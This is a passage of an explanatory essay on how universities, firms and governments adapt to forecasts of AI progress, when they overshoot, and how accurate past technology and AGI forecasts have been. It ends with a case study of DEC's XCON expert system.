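# How institutions adapt to forecasts of AI progress, and how often they overshoot

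## What forecasts ask of institutions, and what counts as overshooting

Universities, armed forces, governments and firms often change their staff, structure, spending or programmes because of a forecast about a technology, before the technology can do what the forecast describes. Such a change is an adaptation, and it can prove wise, premature or far too large.

In an invented case, an adviser tells the head of a university in late 2026 that within five years AI will do the work that audit firms now give to their newest accountants. The university admits 200 students a year to a four-year accounting degree. Students who start in autumn 2027 will graduate in 2031, the year by which the adviser expects the change. The university can close the degree, halve the intake, rewrite the courses or leave everything alone, which is also a decision because it commits another 200 students to the old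 plan.

### Capability, adoption and effect

The adviser has treated three predictions as one. A capability forecast is about what a technology will be able to do, for example that by 2031 an AI system will be able to carry out the yearly audit of a mid-sized company as accurately as a team of junior accountants, at no greater cost. An adoption forecast is about how widely people will use the technology, for example that by 2031 half of all audit firms will hand most of their audits to such a system. An effect forecast is about what that use will change, for example that audit firms will hire 60% fewer accounting graduates.

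Any of these forecasts can be wrong while the others are right. The system may work, but regulators may insist that a qualified person check every account. Firms may also adopt it and keep hiring, because cheaper audits bring in more clients and someone has to supervise the system. The university needs the effect forecast, but the evidence its adviser can most easily show, such as test scores, is about capability.

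The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, similarly separates the invention of AI methods, the development of products from them, and the adoption and spread of those products. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect large economic effects to take decades. They offer this as a worldview and do not try to prove it, and a reader can accept the distinction without accepting the timetable.

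Experts' disagreements also show the gap between what AI can do and what effect it has. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and members of the public to predict the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The scenarios described only capability, and counted a system as able to do a task only if it worked as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Respondents had to judge for themselves how far regulation or awkward integration would delay its use. The average economist gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, yet the median forecast of annual growth was 2.5%, half a point above the usual medium-run baseline. Experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would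 do to the economy, and less because they had different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. The study covered a national economy, so the proportions may not carry over to a degree programme. Still, the university could become much surer about capability and remain unsure how many accountants to train. Some forecasters now ask about capability and effects separately. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, put monthly questions about capabilities, adoption and impact to 339 experts.

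Forecasts of a technology's effects can be badly wrong even when the technology advances. In 1964 a group that included the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the chemist Linus Pauling warned President Johnson that automation would make most work unnecessary, and asked for measures to ease the country towards "non-employment" as the norm. No urgent loss of jobs followed, according to *The Cybernation Revolution*, a Free Systems newsletter essay on the episode. Computers did spread through the American economy over the following decades.

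### Three waves

Institutions have faced forecasts of this sort in three waves, each around a different technology.

An expert system is a program that applies hand-written rules to a narrow problem. Its builders interviewed specialists, turned their answers into rules, ran the rules on test cases and went back to the specialists when the program erred. Mycin, a well-known early example from Stanford, diagnosed blood infections. A MOOC (massive open online course) is an internet course that anyone can take, often for free. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text. Current chatbots run on LLMs, as do AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with many steps. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, treats LLMs as a new way of capturing knowledge. Engineers once coded knowledge by hand, whereas an LLM learns it from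 the internet, where it is plentiful but often inaccurate.

- Expert systems, 1980s. Japan announced its Fifth Generation computing project in 1981, DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a large AI programme in 1983, and by 1985 commercial investment ran at roughly $1 billion a year. The market collapsed around the end of the decade, as buyers found the systems brittle and expensive to maintain.
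- MOOCs, from 2011. Stanford opened several computing courses to the world in autumn 2011, and the course providers Coursera, Udacity and edX all started work within about a year. Campus teaching did not give way to them in the decade that followed.
- LLMs, from 2017. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At one leading AI conference, Senator counted one paper with LLMs in its title in 2022 and 264 in 2025.

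Many forecasts in the LLM wave rely on the concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable intellectual work at or above human level. Definitions vary, and Karger and colleagues have in mind systems that outperform the vast majority of current workers, especially in office jobs. Two forecasters who agree about the technology can still name different years because they define AGI differently.

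Writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original predictions and concluded that the excitement about AI in the early 1980s concerned commercially useful programs for narrow purposes. Hopes of human-level machines had peaked between 1956 and 1973. The record of expert systems is therefore most relevant to forecasts about particular tools, and only loosely relevant to forecasts about AGI.

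### Overshoot and undershoot

An overshoot is a commitment that proves larger, earlier or harder to undo than events justify. If the university closes its accounting degree in 2027 and audit firms are hiring as many graduates as before in 2031, the commitment was too large. If hiring does collapse, but not until 2038, the university was right about the direction but acted too early, and it has turned away seven years of students who would have found work. The internet is a precedent. Senator counts it among the booms whose promise came true, after the hype of the late 1990s, but a firm could have built for its eventual customers several years too soon and failed before they arrived.

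How easily an institution can reverse its response to a forecast matters separately from the size of that response. A university that halves its intake can raise it again at the next admissions round, while one that dismisses its lecturers and lets its professional accreditation lapse may need most of a decade to recover from the same forecast error.

An undershoot is a commitment that proves too small or too late. If the university keeps admitting 200 students a year and the jobs vanish, the students bear much of the harm. An institution can make both errors at once, as when a firm buys far too much software and trains far too few people to use it.

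Environmental regulation provides a stricter test of overshooting than the history of computing does. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases in which critics claimed that governments had regulated something harmless. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had imposed a measure and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases qualified, including the American response to swine flu in 1976. About a third turned out to be real risks, and Hansen and Tickner classified another third as "the jury is still out". Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that their criteria were questionable and that they had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. The number of false alarms depends heavily on how one classifies the unsettled cases.

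Both requirements suit technology forecasts. An institution can overshoot only if it has committed something, so a press release about AI does not count. Many adaptations to LLMs are also too recent to judge, so classifying them all as successes or failures will be misleading.

### Forecast error and response error

Forecast error is the gap between what someone predicted and what happened, including any difference in timing. Response error is a poor choice given what the decision-makers knew at the time, whether or not the forecast came true. An institution can therefore overshoot without making a response error.

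Suppose the university, after hearing its adviser, estimates a 30% chance that graduate hiring will collapse by 2031. It would lose $20 million in a collapse if it had done nothing. Halving the intake costs $2 million whether or not hiring collapses, and would prevent $10 million of that loss. Closing the degree costs $8 million either way, and would prevent all of it. A precaution is better than doing nothing when the probability of the loss, times the amount of loss it prevents, exceeds its cost. Halving the intake has an expected saving of 0.3 × $10 million, or $3 million, which is more than its $2 million cost. Closing the degree has an expected saving of 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million, which is less than its $8 million cost. The university should therefore halve its intake at a 30% probability.

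| What happens by 2031 | University halves the intake (sound at 30%) | University closes the degree (poor at 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring collapses, as the adviser forecast | Undershoot without response error; total cost $12 million | Response error hidden by luck; total cost $8 million |
| Hiring holds up, and the forecast fails | Overshoot without response error; total cost $2 million | Overshoot and response error; total cost $8 million |

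On these figures, the sensible choice will overshoot in seven futures out of ten, and in the other three the reckless choice will look far-sighted. After an overshoot, a trustee who looks back in 2031 at empty places and lost fees will see waste, although the university would be right to make the sensible choice again with the same information.

People find it hard to tell the two errors apart. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students pairs of medical cases that differed only in their outcomes. In one pair, a physician performed a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but adds years of life to the rest. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, though they had all the information the physician had. Across all the pairs, they preferred the decision with the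 good outcome 44% of the time and the one with the bad outcome 9% of the time. The sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a replication with 692 participants. Much of what we know about past technology waves comes from accounts written after the outcome was known, and the same bias probably affects them.

The outcome is still some evidence, though. Baron and Hershey allow that someone who does not know what the decision-maker knew may reasonably treat a bad result as a hint that there were warning signs. Outsiders judging institutions are usually in that position. Documents from the time are better evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985), the market-research firm INPUT told its corporate clients that expert systems tended to fail at the edges of their narrow subjects and needed excessive maintenance, and that the media,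 not users, were generating most of the excitement. INPUT had reached these conclusions by reading, talking to knowledgeable people and, in its own word, "intuitively", so they did not prove what would follow. But a firm that staked an important operation on the technology in 1986 could have known better. INPUT still advised clients to set up a small research group and start with a problem that was not critical, a commitment they could easily have reversed.

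### Why institutions act on forecasts at all

Many institutions cannot wait to see whether a forecast proves right, even though progress often falls short of what was predicted. A degree takes four years, and armies take longer than that to develop equipment and train people to use it. An institution with a long lead time has to act on some forecast, even if it is only the unstated assumption that nothing will change.

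Competition adds to the pressure, because the loss from falling behind may be much greater than the cost of an unnecessary investment. People with a stake in the investment can exploit this pressure. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a 2024 column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, fear of Japan led the American government to spend public money on the field in the early 1980s. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor most closely associated with expert systems, warned that only massive public investment in them could keep Japan from overtaking the United States in computing. He also co-founded three expert systems companies.

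Institutions also copy one another. The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), describe three processes that make organizations in the same field increasingly alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others an organization depends on. Mimetic change is imitation, which is more likely when goals are vague or a technology is poorly understood. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members bring the same training to each employer. The accounting school might change its courses because an accreditor demands AI content, because a more famous university has done so, or because its dean learned at a professional meeting that modern schools do this. None of these reasons depends on whether the forecast is true. Tingling and Parent likewise argue that imitation can override an organization's own evaluation when it buys technology.

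*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) explains where the models that institutions copy come from. It defines a management fashion as a passing collective belief, spread by consultants, management gurus, business media and business schools, that some technique leads management progress. Managers need to appear rational and up to date to the people whose support they depend on, and using the fashionable technique helps them do so when nobody can tell which one works. The paper's example is the quality circle, a meeting in which workers discuss how to improve their product. By one estimate, 90% of Fortune 500 companies adopted quality circles in the early 1980s, but a later survey found that more than 80% of those that adopted them in that decade had dropped them by 1987. This was a mild overshoot because meetings are easy to cancel.

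A fashionable technique can still be useful. Abrahamson argues that managers also adopt new techniques in response to real technical and economic change, and his earlier article, *Managerial Fads and Fashions* (1991), argued that the processes that spread efficient innovations can operate alongside those that spread inefficient ones. The popularity of an adaptation is therefore weak evidence of whether it is useful, and may be weakest when institutions rely on it most. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* reports that uncertainty led organizations to copy common practices, and sometimes the practices of particular kinds of organization, but did not make them more likely to copy what had worked. If twenty universities have closed their accounting degrees, most of them after looking at the others, a twenty-first can learn very little from those closures about the future of auditing.

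Investors and business partners now push in the same direction. They increasingly expect firms to show that they use AI, according to *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026), and some firms respond by only appearing to use it. This may deceive investors, but it commits the firm to little. Managers who take the enthusiasm at face value are at greater risk of overshooting, and public discussion gives them little help. Abrahamson and Fairchild's *Management Fashion* (1999) found that discussion of a technique was emotional and uncritical while its popularity grew, and became reasoned and qualified only once it was in decline.

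## Judging the forecast: what it predicts and how often such forecasts come true

Before committing resources based on a forecast, an institution can restate it with a date and a way to test it, decide whether it concerns capability, adoption or effect, look into the forecaster's record and interests, and plan for a wider range of outcomes. It can do this without being better at prediction than the forecaster. The National Academies, in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), counted a forecast as successful if it led to better decisions than people would have made without it. By that standard, a rough forecast may be good enough for one decision and useless for another.

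### A date and a test

The university's adviser predicted that within five years AI will do the work that audit firms now give to their newest accountants. Nobody could prove this wrong, because the adviser might mean all of the work or most of it, at every firm or only the largest. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) collects old forecasts that show why precision matters. In 1972 someone predicted a carbon dioxide concentration of 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would come into use between 1972 and 1988 cannot be scored, because its makers never defined "reliable".

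The university could test a version that gives a 70% probability that the country's ten largest audit firms will hire at least 60% fewer accounting graduates in 2031 than in 2026. The probability matters because someone who is right half the time has a good record if they claimed to be 50% sure, but a terrible one if they claimed 90%. The university should also note what the recent hiring trend alone would predict, so that it can tell a skilful forecast from an easy one. It should name the person who will check the forecast, because Muehlhauser found no sign that anyone connected with even the most prominent long-range forecasting exercises had gone back to score them.

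Restating the forecast also shows that it predicts an effect of AI rather than a capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organization RAND, notes that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its economic consequences. So one expert can expect AGI by 2030 and another can expect no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both may be right.

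Wording can shift a forecast by decades even when the subject stays the same. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent saw an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. The median date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, and both told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues gives two explanations for the gap. Its summary says the later date also requires economic deployment, while a later chapter attributes the gap to wording. Only the second explanation fits the survey's questions. LLMs drafted most of the review's text and human researchers checked it,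 so it is worth checking any figure against the original paper before relying on it.

### How older technology forecasts turned out

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and counted it as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized". About 45% of the forecasts met that standard. About 80% of those in computing and communications were right, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Kahn and Wiener did well on business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and badly on human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

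Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better, writing that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2017) tested whether they meant this literally by looking at the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds of between one to five and five to one. Five to one is a probability of 83%, so they must have given everything on the main list a higher probability than that. They were right 45% of the time, so they were badly overconfident, although many of the items were vague enough for the judges to disagree about them.

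The record of military technology forecasts looks better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions about the year 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a US Army study and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the predictions from 0 to 1. They could skip predictions outside their fields, so four to ten scientists judged each one. A technology counted as real if anyone in the world had built and qualified a working system, put it on sale, or fielded it even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Predictions about information technologies, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, and those about physical technologies, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

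These scores probably overstate the forecasters' accuracy. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess and, as they acknowledge, did not count technologies that appeared but that nobody had predicted. The scores also slightly exaggerate the gap between information and physical technologies. The lowest-scoring category, weapons fired at visible targets, has nine predictions, including two contradictory pairs. One author expected laser weapons on aircraft and another expected none, and the same happened with electromagnetic guns, so one prediction in each pair had to lose points however predictable the technology was. Still, Albright found a similar advantage for computing with a different set of forecasts.

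Timing is a harder test. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could miss by up to three years. By that rule, according to Kott and Perconti, 38–39% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, and 14% of longer ones. Of the nine forecast attributes Fye and colleagues tested, only time horizon and method had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Predicted dates were too early about as often as they were too late.

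Different scoring rules may explain most of the gap between 76% and 14%. If someone predicted in 1995 that laser-guided tank rounds would exist by 2020, and the first ones appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as correct. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the rounds arrived seven years before a window that ran from about 2012 to 2027. The two studies also scored different forecasts, so it is unclear exactly how much of the gap comes from the rules. But the university's decision depends on timing, so 14% is the more relevant figure.

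Reviewers still disagree about how accurate long-range forecasts are. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, looked for systematic evidence and concluded mainly that the record is hard to judge. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed many old predictions for *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* and thinks the record is quite bad. Muehlhauser paid the researchers behind the Fye study to repeat it with only long-range forecasts, and he also found the results hard to learn from, partly because nobody knows how well a simple guess would have done on the same questions.

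### What people predicted about AI

Sceptics often point to the failed AI forecasts of the past. When Muehlhauser checked the original sources for the 2016 study, some of these forecasts proved less extravagant than their reputation. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, including work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services. His forecast was bold about what machines would be able to do but fairly cautious about the effects. Sceptics also cite a 1970 article in *Life* magazine that quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the reporter may have been careless, since the article also got Alan Turing's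 first name wrong.

Other forecasts set dates that were too early. In 1957 Simon expected a computer to be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over scientific research around 1978, and by 1970 he had moved a similar prediction to about 1994. Experts as a group were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, while 42% correctly expected them to take more than 50.

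Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Sarma and colleagues report two of their findings: experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed, and forecasters tended to predict human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were asked. The evidence for this pattern is thin. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a similar collection of 65 forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who gathered the forecasts had worked with an institute that one of those futurists co-founded. A search among machine learning researchers might have produced quite different dates.

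Expertise in AI does not establish that someone can predict when advanced AI will arrive, and no one has a track record of predicting this correctly, because it has not happened yet.

### How forecasts have done since 2020

Since about 2020, forecasters have more often been surprised by how fast AI improved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, subject experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) underestimated progress on three standard tests covering mathematics, academic knowledge and reading comprehension.

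Models built on measurable trends also underestimated the pace of progress. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a human-level system, using comparisons with the human brain and other biological quantities, and projected when someone could afford it. The median was around 2050. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that Cotra's speculative biological comparisons held up well and that the error came from other assumptions. Sarma and colleagues attribute the error to faster growth in computing power and training efficiency than Cotra had assumed. With updated figures, such models give central estimates around 2030. Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods predict timing best,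 but these methods still depend on accurate growth rates.

In 2022 the median AI researcher expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the median had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although the site's definition of AGI is less demanding than most.

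Some forecasters have moved the other way. *AI 2027* (2025), whose lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and advances very quickly. In late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. Eli Lifland, a co-author, at one point had a median estimate of around 2031. An institution that had planned around the title would have treated the date in one scenario as its authors' firm prediction, and then had to revise its plans within the year.

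The newest large survey of experts gives later dates than either of them. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports answers from April and May 2026 by the panel run by Murphy and colleagues. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

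The survey's headline date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which has an 80% chance according to the survey. If it does, the chance of arrival is 50% by 2050 and 25% by 2039, so the overall probabilities are 40% (0.8 × 0.5) and 20% (0.8 × 0.25). These figures are approximate because the medians come from different people. Citing the survey as saying that AGI is more likely than not by 2050 would misstate the experts' answers.

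Forecasts whose target dates have passed are more useful for judging accuracy than forecasts about the distant future. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people's predictions for 2025, made around the end of 2024.

| Question | Kind | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | Capability | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
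| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | Capability | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: security competition tasks | Capability | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | Capability | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | Capability | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Adoption | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
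| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | Effect | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were not typical, since most came through one newsletter and its social media account, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The starting values in the table were also slightly out of date, because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. The forecasters expected faster progress than almost anyone, yet their forecasts were about right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one.

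### Is capability faster than expected, and its effects slower?

Many people now think that AI capability advances faster than forecast, while its adoption and effects come more slowly than forecast. For the years since 2020, the benchmark contests provide reasonably good evidence for the first claim, and a later result points the same way. In April 2026, the expert panel's median prediction was that by the end of the year an AI system would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. On 8 May, the evaluator METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

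Predictions about AI's forecasting ability are another example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argued in 2026 that such systems had arrived, citing their profits on prediction markets. In the 1950s and 1960s, by contrast, Simon's and Good's forecasts of AI capabilities were decades too early. The recent pattern of forecasts being too slow has occurred while spending on computing power grew unusually quickly, and it could end when that growth does.

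Forecasts of adoption have a more mixed record. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks made dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, which he scores in public every year. According to *The Overestimate* (thesythesis.ai, 2026), he meant to be pessimistic but was still too optimistic about how soon people would use these technologies. Factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into higher productivity across whole industries. Yet ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and AI companies' revenue grew to nearly twice what an enthusiastic group had predicted. The difference may be that people can buy software in an afternoon, whereas a self-driving taxi needs vehicles, permits and insurance, and a factory needs a new layout. Revenue and sign-ups are a much better measure of how fast people buy a technology than of how deeply they have rebuilt their work around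 it.

For forecasts of effects, the claim relies mostly on well-known failures, such as the 1964 warning about automation and the 2016 prediction that AI would soon replace radiologists. People remember these forecasts because they failed, which makes them a poor sample. The 2025 contest adds one mild case, since public concern about technology rose less than forecasters expected. Forecasts of AI's likely impact by 2040 can't be scored for years, but the panel's superforecasters raised theirs between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Their average rating went from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-level scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century".

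Epoch AI suggests that forecasters do better on benchmarks partly because they have more good data to extrapolate. Albright offered a similar reason for the success of the 1967 computing forecasts, which was that forecasters could already see machines getting steadily better and cheaper. If this is right, the university should give more weight to forecasts based on a long, regular series of measurements, whatever their subject. Counts of graduate hiring are such a series, but they record what firms did before AI could audit anything, and the adviser is predicting that hiring will break from that pattern.

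### Interests, signals and forecasts that change the outcome

The companies with the most money in AI also tend to forecast the earliest dates. In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Companies have an interest in such forecasts because investors, customers and regulators respond to them. That interest does not make a forecast false, and a company may well know more than outsiders do. A forecaster's interests can also extend to the evidence. OpenAI paid for the development of the math benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its model's score.

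Because no forecaster has a record on AGI, Sarma and colleagues rated the kinds of evidence that people use to predict it.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of computing power for training | High | Computing power is necessary for capability but does not guarantee it |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| AGI forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and the groups of forecasters may be biased |
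| Continued scaling laws (regular gains from more computing power and data) | Medium | The relationship may break if methods change |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date a lot |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast the technology will spread |

A "high" rating means that a signal is consistent and independent, not that it is accurate. Even the independence is doubtful in places. Sarma and colleagues themselves note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same errors, and that companies may invest because they fear losing to a rival. If so, rising investment and earlier forecast dates could both reflect the same belief. The university's question, how many accountants firms will hire, falls in the category with the lowest rating.

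Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's 1965 observation about the growing number of components on a chip became a target for the semiconductor industry, whose trade association wrote it into its technology roadmaps. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it did not keep pace. The shared target helped the industry by letting suppliers and manufacturers plan around the same dates, but it also makes Moore's law a poor guide to how well people can predict a technology whose makers have not agreed on a schedule.

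Acting on an effect forecast can make it more or less likely to come true. If audit firms believe the adviser, they may stop hiring graduates before AI can do the work, and the forecast will seem to have come true. If universities believe it and close their degrees, graduates will become scarce, and the firms that still need them will pay more to hire them. The university cannot assume that its own response won't affect the outcome, particularly if many others are reading the same report.

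### Widening the range

Few forecasts include a realistic range, so the institution has to supply one. The adviser's five-year horizon runs from late 2026 to late 2031. Under the rule Fye and colleagues used, the forecast would count as correct if hiring collapsed between about mid-2030 and mid-2033, and fewer than four in ten forecasts with such horizons met that test. The university should therefore allow for the possibility that hiring collapses well before 2030, well after 2033, or never.

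A university can estimate how likely a forecast of falling graduate hiring is to come true by assigning a probability to each step. Suppose it gives an 80% chance that AI will be able to do the work by 2031, a 60% chance that most large firms will then use it that way, and a 50% chance that they will respond by cutting graduate hiring by 60% or more. The combined probability is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%. Raising the first figure to 95% increases this to only about 29%, while raising the last to 80% increases it to 38%. The university would therefore learn more from a week of asking audit partners how they staff their teams than from another report on benchmarks. The true probability may be somewhat higher, because the calculation leaves out other routes to the same result, such as firms cutting hiring in anticipation of AI.

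A decision can be clear even when the probability is uncertain. On the costs in the earlier example, halving the intake is better than doing nothing once the chance of a collapse exceeds 20%, and closing the degree is better than halving only when it exceeds 60%. If the university's estimates all fall between those two figures, it can halve the intake without agreeing on a single estimate.

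## Installing the technology: expert systems and language-model pilots

If an audit firm believes the university's adviser, it can install an AI system in every office next year, try one in a single office, or wait until the products are cheaper and other firms have found their faults. Installing it everywhere brings any gains soonest, but the firm would have to retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures before it knew how the system handled its own clients' accounts. Waiting avoids that expense, but the firm learns nothing about supervising such a system. A trial is often the right choice, provided it exposes the system to whatever would later make people abandon it. That includes problems other than wrong answers, since companies in the 1980s dropped many expert systems whose answers were good.

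### XCON at Digital Equipment

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, let customers choose the parts for their VAX computers from about 400 components. A typical machine had about 90, and roughly a fifth of orders arrived with something missing. Technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams showing the factory where every part went. DEC had tried and failed three times to automate the job with ordinary software.

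In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University proposed an expert system instead, which he called R1 and DEC later renamed XCON. McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* that the manager in charge wanted to believe in it but would not pay for it, so the university supported a prototype. The prototype had about 250 rules and took three person-months to write.

Each rule paired a set of conditions with an action. Under one rule, roughly, the program checked for panel space if it was placing circuit boards, the next board was a certain kind of terminal interface, and a suitable slot was free. On each cycle the program compared its rules with the order and the layout so far, chose one whose conditions held, generally the most specific, and carried out its action. A typical order took about 1,000 steps.

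McDermott had expected the program to propose layouts, test them and undo mistakes. But the parts could always be placed in an order that made backtracking unnecessary, so the task was unusually well suited to rules. The choice of machine was also lucky. The team nearly began with DEC's PDP-11 line, which had more than ten times as many components, and McDermott believes the company would then never have adopted R1.

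In autumn 1979 six experts examined the program's layouts for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes. Ten of these were at a finer level of detail than the human editors worked out. DEC began using the program in January 1980, with a former editor checking every diagram. Managers expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon. Between May and December, plant staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders.

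Those reports fell fairly evenly into five classes. Two of them, misunderstandings by the person reporting and errors in data that staff had typed in, were not the program's fault. The other three concerned the program's rules or its parts list, which suggests real faults in nearly a quarter of orders. The test of fifty orders had been far too small to reveal them. It had also missed a mismatch between R1 and the way the factory worked. R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders, as its designers intended, but factory staff wanted to assemble what the customer had ordered while someone telephoned to ask about the rest. McDermott and two DEC engineers fixed this in less than a month of work.

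DEC set up a 12-person group to maintain the program. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, the group needed about a year and much help from the university before it could take over the work. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reports that DEC almost cancelled the project three times, partly because the word "expert" had led people to expect expert performance immediately. McDermott thought the project survived because the number of people involved grew slowly and its spokesmen worked hard to stop colleagues expecting too much.

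By 1986 it was configuring more than 97% of VAX-11 orders. Development took less than one person-year up to the 1979 test and more than 50 in total. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the saving at $25 million a year, presumably DEC's figure. If a person-year cost $200,000, which is probably high for the period, development cost about $10 million, less than five months of savings.

Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That meant DEC's staff were changing some 3,100 rules a year, four times as many as the program contained when it passed its test. XCON still worked well but was getting harder to alter, and DEC developed a new programming language in which to rebuild it. The upkeep was worth the expense because DEC had a costly bottleneck that it already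 understood. A company without one would have taken on the same upkeep for much less benefit.

### What other firms bought

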